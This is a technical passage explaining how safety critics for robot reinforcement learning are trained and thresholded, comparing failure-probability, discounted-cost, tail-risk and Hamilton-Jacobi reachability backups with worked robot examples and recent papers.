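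The experiments compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps on flat and uneven ground, with random pushes and noisy actions disturbing the robot. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best overall results. With H = 1, the critic reacted too late. With H = 50, it was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered the robot's reward and sometimes made it fall more often. However, the paper's list of settings gives H = 5, so anyone reproducing the results should check which value the code uses.

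A horizon of 25 suits a robot that loses its balance in well under a second. It would not help in our dead end:

| Option | H = 25 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Dead end | 0 | 1 |
| Puddle | 0 | 0 |

The probability of failure within H steps ignores failures after step H, whereas a discounted score gives later failures gradually less weight. The advantage of the fixed horizon is that an action passes if its probability of causing failure within H steps is at most ε, which a reviewer can check directly against recorded runs.

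This holds only if the classifier outputs a real probability, and common training tricks prevent that. Ju and colleagues use three. They fill 80 per cent of each training batch with unsafe examples, because falls become rare as the robot improves. If only 2 per cent of the recorded states are unsafe, this makes the odds of "unsafe" 196 times too high, and a state with a true failure risk of 1 per cent gets a prediction of about 66 per cent. They also give less weight to failures further ahead, so that one 25 steps ahead counts for about 0.28 of a full example. Finally, they train five networks and base the estimate on the more pessimistic ones.

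Each of these may make the robot safer, and the paper's aim is a cautious score rather than an exact one. But ε = 0.1 on such a critic can't be read as a 10 per cent risk. In this example, dividing the predicted odds by 196 undoes the distortion from the mixed batches, but the other two distortions have no such simple correction.

The results hint at this caution. On flat ground, the critic warned of a fall about 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for a previous fall predictor. Early warning is useful, but with a 25-step horizon, the correct label 30 steps before a fall is still "safe".

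### Predicting safe arrival instead

Discounting lowers the probability that a critic predicts, so a critic that predicts failure underestimates risk, while one that predicts a good outcome overestimates it.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use such a value. They choose a small region in which a simple controller can provably keep the machine safe for ever. The critic predicts whether the machine will reach this region without failing first:

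- Inside the region, the value is 1.
- In a failure state, it is 0.
- Anywhere else, it is γ times the value at the next step.

Their setting is deterministic, so the value is γ^N if the machine arrives safely after N steps and 0 if it never does. In a random setting, the value is the average of γ^N over all runs, with unsuccessful runs counted as 0.

Subtracting the value from 1 gives a danger score that can be used for vetoes. Suppose our robot has a charging dock where it is permanently safe. It reaches the dock at step 10 if it goes through the puddle, or if it takes the shortcut without falling. It never reaches the dock from the dead end.

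| Option | True chance of not arriving safely | Danger score, γ = 0.99 | Danger score, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Dead end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Puddle | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The dead end now scores highest at every discount. At γ = 0.9, the critic greatly overestimates the danger of the other two options, but a threshold of 0.7 would still classify all three correctly.

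*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with random outcomes the discounted value is never greater than the true probability of safe arrival, because each successful run should count as 1 and discounting can only reduce that. If the danger score is at most ε, the chance of not arriving safely is therefore also at most ε. Unlike the ε/γ^H bound, this guarantee doesn't weaken with distance, but it still requires an exact critic and a machine that follows the evaluated policy.

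The drawback is that a safe but slow route gets a high danger score. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the filter rejects a perfectly safe route if the dock is more than 10 steps away. Allowing a route that is sure to reach the dock after 100 steps requires γ of about 0.999. A robot that patrols safely forever without docking gets a danger score of 1. The method therefore suits machines that have a safe place to return to, provided the designer can specify where it is.

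Pan and colleagues correct for slow routes by training a second network on successful runs only. This network predicts the average of γ^N among those runs, and they divide the critic's value by that prediction. For the shortcut at γ = 0.9, the value is 0.314 and the average among successful runs is 0.349, so dividing gives the true probability, 0.90. In a small grid world, the corrected estimates were much closer to the true probabilities. But the correction loses the guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. If the second network's output is 10 per cent too low, safe arrival looks 11 per cent more likely than it is, and the filter may pass actions that it should veto.

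Safe arrival is also hard to learn when the target is far away, because the critic gets no signal until a run reaches the target. Pan and colleagues therefore add a signal that varies outside the target, in a form that keeps the lower bound before the correction. In a simulated one-legged hopper with noisy actions, the share of successful runs rose from 32 to 94 per cent with the same amount of training.

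Yun and colleagues use the critic only to train a backup policy that brings the machine back to the safe region. At every step, the filter simulates this policy with a known model of the machine and adjusts the proposed action so that a safe return stays possible. They recorded no violations in 10,000 test episodes each for a simulated vehicle and a simulated quadrotor. The learned backup policy also let the machine move more freely than a hand-designed one did. From states close to the quadrotor's height limit, the learned policy recovered 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the hand-designed one. A poorly trained critic would restrict the machine's movement more, but it would not break the safety guarantee, which depends on the model being right.

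## Predicting discounted expected cost

A critic for the probability of failure stops counting at the first violation, so a robot that touches a wall once scores the same as one that scrapes along it for fifty steps. A critic for discounted expected cost keeps counting. Its backup is the reward backup from the first section, with the cost c in place of the reward:

Q(s,a) = c(s) + γ × average Q(s′,a′)

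We call this the sum backup. With γ below 1 it is a contraction, so 0 is the only solution for the two patrol rooms that were a problem for the undiscounted probability. If a run can contain only one violation, with a cost of 1, the sum backup gives the first-hit value. The two targets differ only when violations repeat or have different costs.

### From a budget for the whole run to a veto on one action

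The sum backup comes from the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. It adds a cost to the standard model, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected discounted cost from the start stays within a limit. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to cost having the same mathematical form as reward. An algorithm can subtract λ times the cost from the reward, learn as usual, and raise λ whenever the expected discounted cost is over the limit.

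A limit on expected cost from the start of a run is weaker than a veto. Suppose each fall has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the limit is 0.1. If a policy enters our robot's dead end in 16 per cent of runs and does something harmless in the rest, and the discounted cost of the fall is 0.605, its expected cost is 0.16 × 0.605 = 0.097. The policy meets the limit even though about one run in six ends in a fall. The best policies under such a limit are often random in this way.

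*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tightens the limit by applying it to the cost still to come after every history the policy can reach. One step into the dead end, that cost is 0.611, so a limit of 0.1 applied this way rules out the policy. A safety critic evaluates each action separately. It predicts a cost of 0.605 for the action that enters the dead end, however rarely the policy chooses it, so a filter with ε = 0.1 always vetoes that action.

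### What an average lets through

A threshold on this score bounds the average amount of violation. A scrape that is certain to happen and has a cost of 1 gets the same score as a 1 per cent chance of a crash with a cost of 100 at the same step. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the safety guarantees of constrained methods as only probabilistic.

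The discounted expected cost gives one general bound on individual runs, Markov's inequality. If the expected cost is at most ε, the share of runs with a discounted cost of x or more is at most ε/x. With ε = 2.5, up to a quarter of runs may have a cost of 10 or more.

The average gives an awkward ranking for our robot. The first column of scores counts 1 for every step with a violation, whether it is a wet wheel or a fall. All scores use γ = 0.99.

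| Option | Every violation costs 1 | A fall costs 10 | A fall costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Dead end | 0.605 | 6.05 | 60.5 |
| Shortcut | 0.098 | 0.98 | 9.8 |

With equal costs, the least serious option has the highest predicted cost, and no threshold rules out the dead end while allowing the puddle. Raising the cost of a fall above about 4.9 fixes this by giving the dead end the highest predicted cost.

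The cost assigned to a fall also sets its weight relative to a step with wet wheels, and the designer has to be willing to defend that weighting. When a fall costs 10, a puddle seven steps long scores 6.7, which is again higher than the dead end. When a fall costs 100, the puddle has to be 94 steps long to score higher. Changing the cost of a fall can't correct a bad choice of discount. At γ = 0.9 the shortcut scores higher than the dead end, and since both end in the same kind of fall, raising its cost multiplies both scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Training one critic for falls and another for wet wheels, each with its own threshold, avoids the need to weigh one against the other.

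### Converting an episode budget

Users usually state a cost limit as an undiscounted total per episode. In the widely used Safety-Gymnasium tasks that Tetteh and Fleming (2026) study in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the limit is a total cost of 25 in an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The algorithms train their critics on discounted totals, while the evaluation adds up the costs without discounting. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) warns that the limit has to be on the same scale as the critic's prediction. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 on the discounted total would be far too lax, since even a violation costing 1 on every step forever adds up to only 100.

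If the 25 violations are evenly spread, the cost is 0.025 per step, and the discounted total is 0.025 × 100 = 2.5. Other timings give very different totals:

| When the 25 violations happen | Discounted total at step 0, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| In the first 25 steps | 22.2 |
| Evenly spread | 2.5 |
| In the last 25 steps | 0.0012 |

Multiplying the average cost per step by 1/(1 − γ) gives the exact discounted expected cost when the process restarts with probability 1 − γ after each step, as with the random clock in the previous section. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) considers such a process, in which the long-run average reward per step equals 1 − γ times the discounted value. The same algebra holds for costs. An episode with a fixed length of 1,000 steps has no such restarts, so the rule depends on costs being spread evenly across the steps.

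The error can be large. A policy that satisfies the constraint for 367 steps and then violates it on the remaining 633 has a discounted cost of just under 2.5 from the start, so it meets the converted limit even though it commits 25 times the intended number of violations.

Wachi and colleagues track the remaining discounted budget with a recursion that subtracts the present cost and divides the rest by γ. The slack comes from this division, which makes the budget grow by about 1 per cent on each step without a cost. After 367 such steps, a budget of 2.5 has grown to almost 100, enough to allow a violation on every later step.

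A filter that applies the threshold at every step closes this gap. Rearranging the backup gives the average cost now as Q now minus γ times the average Q at the next step. When we add this up over 1,000 steps, each score after the first appears once in full and once multiplied by −γ, which leaves 1 − γ of it. If no executed action scores above ε, the expected undiscounted total is therefore at most

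ε + 999 × 0.01 × ε = 10.99 ε

With ε = 2.5, that is 27.5 violations. To guarantee an expected total of at most 25, ε should be 2.27. This guarantee holds regardless of when violations occur, provided the critic is exact and evaluates the filtered behaviour itself.

### Counting violations and the chance of having any

With costs of 0 or 1 and no discount, the expected cost is the expected number of violated steps. As stated earlier, this number is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation. Both are averages over runs, and a run without violations counts as 0 in each, while a run with violations counts as 1 in the probability and at least 1 in the expected number.

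This argument fails with discounting, because a violation at step τ adds γ^τ, which is less than 1. The dead end always leads to a violation but scores only 0.605, so the score is not an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The discounted cost is always at least the first-hit value, because it includes the first violation and any later ones. The bound from the previous section therefore still applies, so if an action scores at most ε, the probability of a violation within H steps is at most ε/γ^H.

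### When the threshold hardly matters

In some systems a discounted cost identifies exactly which actions are safe, whatever its numbers mean. This needs three conditions:

- The state and action fully determine the next state.
- The critic assumes the safest possible behaviour after the action, so its backup uses the smallest next Q instead of the average.
- Once an action has made a violation unavoidable, the violation follows within T steps of that action.

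The score is calculated for the best available behaviour, so it is 0 if some behaviour avoids every violation. If a violation is unavoidable, the score is at least γ^T, because even the best behaviour incurs a cost of 1 by step T. No score lies between 0 and γ^T, so any threshold in that gap vetoes exactly the actions that make a violation unavoidable. For the dead end, with only falls counted, the gap runs from 0 to 0.605 at γ = 0.99.

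*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out that costs can't cancel because they can't be negative, so a total of 0 means that every cost is 0. The safe set is then the set of states with value 0. The RESPO algorithm also uses a cost value to define which states are persistently safe. *SB-TRPO* (2025) applies this reasoning to policy training by setting the limit on expected discounted cost to zero, arguing that a positive limit explicitly permits some unsafe behaviour. Yun and colleagues prove a similar result for their safe-arrival critic, that discounting changes the values but not which states have a value above zero.

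A neural network rarely outputs exactly 0, so a filter with ε = 0 would veto almost every action. Setting ε in the middle of the gap instead keeps the classification correct as long as every prediction error is smaller than half of γ^T. For the dead end, this allows errors of up to 0.30 at γ = 0.99, but only 0.0026 at γ = 0.9.

When outcomes are random, the expected cost can fall between 0 and 0.605. The shortcut scores 0.098, and a riskier shortcut could score anywhere in that range. The designer then also has to decide what "safe" means. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that some behaviour avoid failure with probability 1, which makes the shortcut unsafe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as lost only if failure within a fixed horizon is unavoidable with high probability, and a 10 per cent risk probably would not qualify.

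### Safe value functions

Many designers don't train a separate safety critic. Instead, they subtract a penalty from the task reward when the machine fails and hope that a policy trained with the ordinary value function will avoid failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works out when this succeeds. It defines a value function as safe if every policy that is optimal for it avoids failure wherever possible and performs the task as well as any other policy that does so.

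The argument uses the same time limit T. A machine in a doomed state can collect reward for at most T steps, and then it pays the penalty p, discounted by at most γ^T. If p is large enough, every doomed state is worth less than every safe one, and an optimal policy never moves from a safe state to a doomed one. A large enough finite penalty exists whenever T does, and a larger one does no harm in theory.

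The required penalty depends heavily on the discount. With rewards between 0 and 1 and failure within 50 steps, their formula gives a penalty of about 68 at γ = 0.99 and about 2,150 at γ = 0.9. For the same case at γ = 0.99, the endless penalty of Thomas and colleagues is about 0.65 per step, or about 65 in total after discounting, so the two analyses give similar results.

If the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty works, and the value function is a cost critic with its sign reversed. Massiani and colleagues show the effect of adding task rewards, using a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They computed the values on a grid at γ = 0.6. The table gives their thresholds with the sign changed so that higher means more dangerous.

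| Task reward | Penalty | Thresholds that separate safe from doomed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit, 0 elsewhere | 1 (any positive penalty is enough) | 0 to 0.0054 |
| 1 near the target height, at any speed | 111 | 0 to 0.004 |
| Charges for high speed and for using the thruster | 136 | 4.53 to 4.54 |

In the second row, the satellite can still earn reward after failure has become unavoidable, so the penalty has to outweigh that reward. In the third row, the penalty applies to behaviour that may be safe, which moves the usable thresholds away from zero to values that are hard to guess. All three ranges of usable thresholds are so narrow that a neural network could easily miss them. This is a good reason to keep task reward out of the safety critic and to give it a γ much closer to 1.

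Massiani and colleagues also advise penalising the earlier of two linked failures. If the robot can no longer turn back once it has passed the last door before the stairwell, penalising it at that door shortens T from 50 steps to a few and widens the gap at any discount.

Penalties are suitable only when the target is zero risk. In another of their examples, a machine can stay safe and earn nothing, or earn 1 and then fail. Under a small limit on discounted risk, the best policy takes the risky action one time in ten. With a penalty, the machine always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, including one that always fails, so no penalty reliably produces the intended 10 per cent.

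### A penalty that does not fade

The gap γ^T shrinks because a fixed penalty fades with distance. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, cancel the fading by making the penalty grow with the time t at which the machine fails:

penalty = 1 / (γ^t × (1 − γ))

While the robot is safe, it earns between 0 and 1 per step, with more for being further from danger. In the dead end at γ = 0.99, the penalty at step 50 is 165, which discounts to 100 at step 0. The robot can't have earned that much before then, so the total is negative. Safe states have positive totals, so zero separates them from dead ends without any assumption about T.

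The drawback of this method is its very wide range of values. A failure at step 1,000 carries a penalty of about 2.3 million at γ = 0.99, so the method needs a limit on episode length. The critic also needs the time t as input.

In theory the threshold is zero, but Sue and colleagues had to tune it to higher values in their experiments. High scores mean safe in this filter, so a higher threshold is stricter. For a simulated car that had to steer around a forbidden circle, they used a parameter search to choose a threshold of 67.38. All test episodes were then safe, but the average reward was only 7, compared with 46 for an unfiltered policy that was almost never safe. A soft robotic limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical needed a threshold of 90, because the simulator used for training had a typical error of about 15 degrees. The limb stayed within its limit on real hardware,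 but Sue and colleagues describe the filter as very conservative.

### Predicting the bad tail

A policy with a low mean cost can still have a few very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget of 25, but the bad episodes each reach four times the budget. *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (2023) points out that a learner that minimises the mean will prefer such a policy to a steady one with a slightly higher mean.

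Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. In the example, it is 100 at α = 0.1. At α = 1, it is the mean cost of all runs.

To predict CVaR, a critic has to learn how the future cost is distributed. One approach assumes a bell curve and learns its mean and standard deviation. The CVaR over the worst tenth of runs is then the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. A bell curve fits rare accidents badly. The shortcut has a mean cost of 0.098 and a standard deviation of 0.294, so the formula gives 0.61. The true CVaR is 0.98, because the worst tenth of runs are exactly the falls, which cost 0.98 each.

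Another approach predicts a set of quantiles. Each quantile is the cost that a given share of runs stay below. The sum backup then applies to the whole set, multiplying each predicted cost at the next step by γ and adding the present cost. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) trains a critic of this type. Tetteh and Fleming use 16 quantiles in their method, OQ-SAC, and average the four highest, which corresponds to α = 0.25.

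With 16 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is the cost that about 97 per cent of runs do not exceed. If an action has a 2 per cent chance of an immediate crash and no other risk, all 16 exact quantiles are 0, whereas an ordinary cost critic's prediction would reflect the 2 per cent chance. OQ-SAC draws a quarter of each training batch from the recorded steps with the highest cost, which helps the critic account for rare events but distorts the distribution it learns.

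The level α affects the ranking of our robot's options, here with a cost of 1 for every violation and γ = 0.99:

| Option | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.98 |
| Dead end | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| Puddle | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

At α = 0.1 the shortcut looks more dangerous than the dead end, because the critic's prediction covers only runs in which the robot falls, and the robot falls sooner on the shortcut. Below α ≈ 0.16, no threshold rules out the dead end while allowing the shortcut. A tail critic guards against bad luck, whereas training a critic to overestimate risk guards against the critic's own errors.

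Tetteh and Fleming measured these tails in policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, running 100 episodes for each trained policy. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. One algorithm met the budget on the easiest task with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

Predicting the tail did not solve the problem on that same task. When a critic with 32 quantiles was tried at several penalty strengths, stronger penalties pushed the reward towards zero while the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130. OQ-SAC did better on four running tasks with a speed limit, keeping the worst tenth within budget in every training run on three of them. But a simpler version that predicts the mean instead of the tail also met the tail budget on the two tasks where it was tested. The evidence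 is thin, with mostly three training runs per result, but it suggests that a tail critic helps only if the agent can do the task safely in the first place. Such a critic also predicts the discounted cost from the present state onwards, whereas these tests measure the undiscounted total over an episode.

CVaR compares whole runs, so it can't identify the worst moment within a run. For example, nothing about the puddle in the table is random, so its score is 2.94 at every level of α. A run with 25 light scrapes that cost 1 each also has the same undiscounted total as a run with a single crash that costs 25, although the worst moment is 25 times worse in the second run. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant of the constrained model, the maximum Markov decision process, that limits the expected value of the largest cost in a run. This distinguishes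 the scrapes from the crash, but it still averages over runs, so the expected value can stay within the limit despite a rare crash if most runs are mild.

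## Predicting the worst future violation

A critic can also predict the worst moment of a run instead of adding up its violations. For this it needs the signed violation margin h. If the next state is certain, the backup is

Q(s,a) = max(h(s), Q(s′,a′))

This max backup keeps the larger of the present margin and the next value, so the result is the largest margin the robot will meet. It is positive if a violation is coming and negative otherwise. Its size measures how bad the worst moment will be. The dead end scores +1, the puddle scores +0.1, and a drive that never comes closer than half a metre to anything scores −0.5.

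The length of a violation no longer affects its score. A puddle scores +0.1 whether it lasts three steps or three hundred, so any threshold from 0.1 to just below 1 rules out the dead end and allows the puddle. The shortcut is harder to handle because its outcome is random.

### A game against the worst case

The max backup comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which a machine can stay safe. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) define the value through a game between a controller and a disturbance such as wind. The controller minimizes the largest future margin, while the disturbance maximizes it within fixed limits. If the value is positive even with the best control, the state is doomed or has already failed; otherwise it is safe. The method is named after the differential equation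 that this value satisfies in continuous time.

Traditional solvers compute the value on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per dimension, a three-dimensional state space needs a million points, and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at about six dimensions, the number needed to describe a drone's position and velocity alone.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a grid, but its standard methods assume payoffs that add up over time. In *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) adapted these methods to use the largest margin over time instead of a sum. They had to change the backup because the plain version doesn't converge reliably. They checked the learned values against exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe regions for simulated machines with up to 18 state dimensions.

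### Why the plain max backup does not settle

Take the robot that patrols between rooms A and B forever, with a margin of −0.5 in both. The max backup requires

Q(A) = max(−0.5, Q(B)) and Q(B) = max(−0.5, Q(A))

The correct value is −0.5 for both rooms, but any shared value above −0.5, such as 0 or +1, also satisfies the equations. If one critic starts with 0.2 in both rooms and another with 0.7, neither changes, and the gap between them stays at 0.5. Taking a maximum never widens the gap between two guesses, but it doesn't always shrink it, so the backup is not a contraction.

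Backups correct underestimates but can leave overestimates in place. If both rooms start at −2, a single backup raises them to −0.5. If both start at +1, they stay there, and the critic predicts a violation that will never happen. Starting from Q = h avoids this on a complete table, because after k rounds each value is the largest margin within k steps. As with the undiscounted failure probability, the starting values give no such protection with a neural network. Castellano and colleagues avoid this problem with their yes-or-no critic.

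### Mixing in the present margin

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, had already found a discounted version of reachability with a single fixed point. For reinforcement learning, Fisac and colleagues use this backup:

Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), Q(s′,a′))

This backup is a contraction because the present margin cancels when we compare two estimates, the maximum doesn't widen the gap between them, and γ shrinks it. As Chen and colleagues explain, we can again read γ as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode stops, the present margin is the final result. The fixed point approaches the true worst margin as γ approaches 1.

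For γ below 1, we can calculate how far the score falls short. Suppose the margin stays at −m while the robot is safe, and the robot then fails with margin d. At the failure itself the score is d. One step earlier it is

(1 − γ) × (−m) + γ × d = −m + (m + d)γ

Each further step back multiplies the second term by γ again, so a failure k steps ahead gives

Q = −m + (m + d)γᵏ

For our robot, m is 0.5 and d is 1. The table shows the score of an action that makes a fall certain.

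| Fall happens in | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | +0.39 | +0.93 | +0.99 |
| 20 steps | −0.32 | +0.73 | +0.97 |
| 50 steps (dead end) | −0.49 | +0.41 | +0.93 |
| 150 steps | −0.50 | −0.17 | +0.79 |
| Furthest fall with a positive score | 10 steps | 109 steps | 1,098 steps |

At γ = 0.9, the dead end scores −0.49, almost the same as a drive with no danger. A filter with a threshold of zero therefore lets the robot enter it. The score turns positive only ten steps before the fall, when no action can prevent it.

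The discounted score can't exceed the true worst margin, because every backup mixes that maximum with a value no larger than it. With an exact critic and a threshold of zero, discounting can therefore make an unsafe state look safe, but it can't make a safe state look unsafe. In *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) object to this family of methods because discounting keeps the learned values from accurately representing the true safe set.

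By the same formula, if a failure can become unavoidable up to D steps ahead, the designer needs a discount γ large enough that γᴰ is above m/(m + d). For the dead end, γ must be above 0.978.

### The scale of the margin changes the horizon

The ratio m/(m + d) depends on how the designer measures safety and danger. Here are four margins with the same boundary between safe and unsafe:

| Margin while safe | Margin at failure | Horizon, γ = 0.9 | Horizon, γ = 0.99 |
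|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1 | 10 steps | 109 steps |
| −5 | +10 | 10 steps | 109 steps |
| −5 | +1 | 1 step | 18 steps |
| −0.5 | +10 | 28 steps | 302 steps |

Multiplying the whole margin by 10 doesn't change the horizon, because every score grows by the same factor. Stretching only the safe side shortens the horizon, and stretching only the unsafe side lengthens it. A robot with five metres of clearance in an open hall therefore gets a later warning than one in a narrow corridor, even if both face the same fall after the same delay. Capping the safe margin at a modest value, such as −0.5, prevents this.

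Combining several constraints can unintentionally change the ratio. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a critic for a car that swerves on a slippery road. One margin measures overlap with an obstacle and another measures loss of stability. They divide each margin by its own positive constant to bring the two to a similar size. They note that this preserves the sign and zero boundary of the margins, but it does not preserve those of the discounted score.

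For example, suppose the obstacle margin stays at −0.5 while the stability margin rises from −5 to +1 in a skid. The larger of the two is −0.5 before the skid and +1 during it, so the horizon at γ = 0.99 is 109 steps. If the designer divides the stability margin by 10, the larger margin reaches only +0.1 during the skid, and the horizon drops to 18 steps.

Jiang and colleagues also replace the maximum of the two margins with a smooth formula,

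h = (1/κ) × log(exp(κ × obstacle margin) + exp(κ × stability margin))

where κ sets how closely it follows the true maximum. The result is always slightly higher than the larger margin, by up to 0.69/κ. This moves the boundary a little towards caution: with κ = 10, a car with both margins at −0.05 already counts as unsafe.

### When danger approaches gradually

So far the margin has jumped from safe to failed. A distance usually shrinks step by step, which gives an earlier signal. As long as the margin never falls along the way, repeating Fisac's backup gives

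Q = h₀ + γ(h₁ − h₀) + γ²(h₂ − h₁) + …

Each worsening of the margin counts less the later it happens. Suppose a machine can't stop and approaches an obstacle at a constant speed. The margin worsens by the same amount at every step, so the discounted sum of all future worsening is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the distance covered in one step. The score can be positive only if contact is fewer than γ/(1 − γ) steps away. That limit is 9 steps at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, no matter how bad the collision is.

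*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses this backup with γ = 0.9 and a threshold of zero on simulated two-armed robots. The margin is the signed distance between an obstacle and the robot or anything it holds. The filter makes 25 decisions per second, so the 9-step limit is 0.36 seconds. If the arm travels only three steps' distance past the obstacle's surface before it stops, the limit drops to 5 steps, or 0.2 seconds. The networks take 73 milliseconds per decision, which would use up nearly two of those steps on a physical robot.

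The filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 64.1 to 39.8 per cent on the types of robot used in training, and to 49.8 per cent on a type left out of training. Task success fell from 32.2 to 23.7 per cent on the training types. The remaining collisions could have many causes, and an arm that stops quickly may not need a longer warning. But anyone adapting the filter to a heavier or faster machine should recalculate the horizon before reusing γ = 0.9.

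### A discount that keeps the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, place the discount elsewhere. In discrete steps and with our sign, their backup is

Q(s,a) = max(h(s), γ × Q(s′,a′))

Repeating the backup gives the largest of h₀, γh₁, γ²h₂ and so on. Because γ is positive, discounting doesn't change a margin's sign, so a violation at any distance makes the score positive. The dead end scores 0.605 at γ = 0.99 and 0.005 at γ = 0.9. With an exact critic, a threshold of zero therefore vetoes the dead end whatever the discount or the scale of the margin. The backup is a contraction because γ shrinks the gap between any two estimates.

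El-Hajj and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and has to avoid a circular area by steering. They compared the learned critic with an undiscounted solution computed on a grid. The values differed in size, as expected, but the boundaries between safe and doomed states lined up well. The paper lists γ = 0.951, although its discount rate of 1 per second and steps of 0.1 seconds give 0.905. In theory the boundary is the same for both values, which is the advantage of this backup.

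### What happens to the safe states

The disadvantage appears in states that are safe forever. Suppose the margin is always −0.5 and we start with Q = −0.5. The first backup gives max(−0.5, −0.5γ), which is −0.495 at γ = 0.99. The next gives −0.490, and the values keep rising towards 0, which is a fixed point because max(−0.5, 0) = 0. The backup is a contraction, so it has no other fixed point.

This agrees with El-Hajj and colleagues' definition for an endless run. They take the most dangerous discounted margin over all future times, and for a permanently safe machine these margins approach zero. They correctly require the value to be strictly on the dangerous side of zero in the result that identifies the doomed states. Elsewhere the paper includes zero, which would label every state doomed over an endless run.

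The opposite mistake is to call a state safe only if its value is strictly on the safe side of zero, as Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) do with the same backup in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. No state passes that test at the exact fixed point. The test can still appear to work if the calculation stops early, because a safe state with a steady margin of −0.5 has the value −0.5γᵏ after k rounds. They adapted the test from a problem in which the machine must also reach a goal. Success in that problem takes a finite number of steps, so the value doesn't shrink to zero.

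The critic therefore gives a comfortable route and a near miss the same value. Suppose one corridor always leaves the robot half a metre of clearance, while in another the clearance drops to 5 centimetres after 20 steps. Both are safe forever, so the sign-keeping backup scores both at 0. Fisac's backup at γ = 0.99 gives −0.50 for the wide corridor and −0.13 for the narrow one, so a threshold of −0.2 would rule out the narrow corridor.

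Over an endless run, the sign-keeping backup has the same fixed point if we replace every negative margin with zero. The fixed point is never negative, so a negative margin is never the maximum, and the measured clearance does not affect the prediction target.

This also makes the threshold harder to set. Any threshold below zero vetoes every action, and at exactly zero, a small positive error in the network's output is enough to veto a safe one. The designer has to choose a slightly positive threshold, which again limits how far ahead the critic can detect a violation. At ε = 0.1, a certain fall with margin +1 goes undetected if it is more than 229 steps away at γ = 0.99, or more than 21 at γ = 0.9, the same limits as for the first-hit value.

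With a finite horizon, the score keeps some of the clearance. If 50 steps remain, a steady margin of −0.5 gives a score of −0.30 at γ = 0.99, but only −0.003 at γ = 0.9. El-Hajj and colleagues derive a version for finite runs that has this property, and its critic needs the remaining time as an input.

Other formulations also give every safe state a value of zero. Solanki and colleagues add up discounted costs that are zero outside the failure region, and prove that the value is zero exactly where failure is avoidable. Ganai and colleagues define the margin as zero whenever the constraint holds, so their value doesn't measure a safe state's clearance, even without a discount. Before copying a threshold from a paper, a designer should check whether safe states can have values below zero there.

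### When the outcome is random

The shortcut fails with probability 0.10 and is otherwise safe, so the backup has to combine two possible futures. One way is to average the next values inside the maximum:

Q(s,a) = max(h(s), average Q(s′,a′))

Without discounting, the shortcut scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × (−0.5) = −0.35, because the clearance in the nine good runs outweighs the fall in the tenth. The score is negative, so a filter with a threshold of zero allows the shortcut.

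More generally, an action that fails with probability p scores −m + (m + d)p. This is at or below zero when p is at most m/(m + d), which is one third for our robot. A threshold of zero therefore allows actions with up to a 33 per cent chance of a fall, even though it appears to forbid failure. If the safe margin were −5, it would allow actions with up to an 83 per cent chance.

The alternative is to use the worst next value that can occur:

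Q(s,a) = max(h(s), worst possible Q(s′,a′))

The shortcut then scores +1 and fails the test. The table adds the two discounts, with γ = 0.99.

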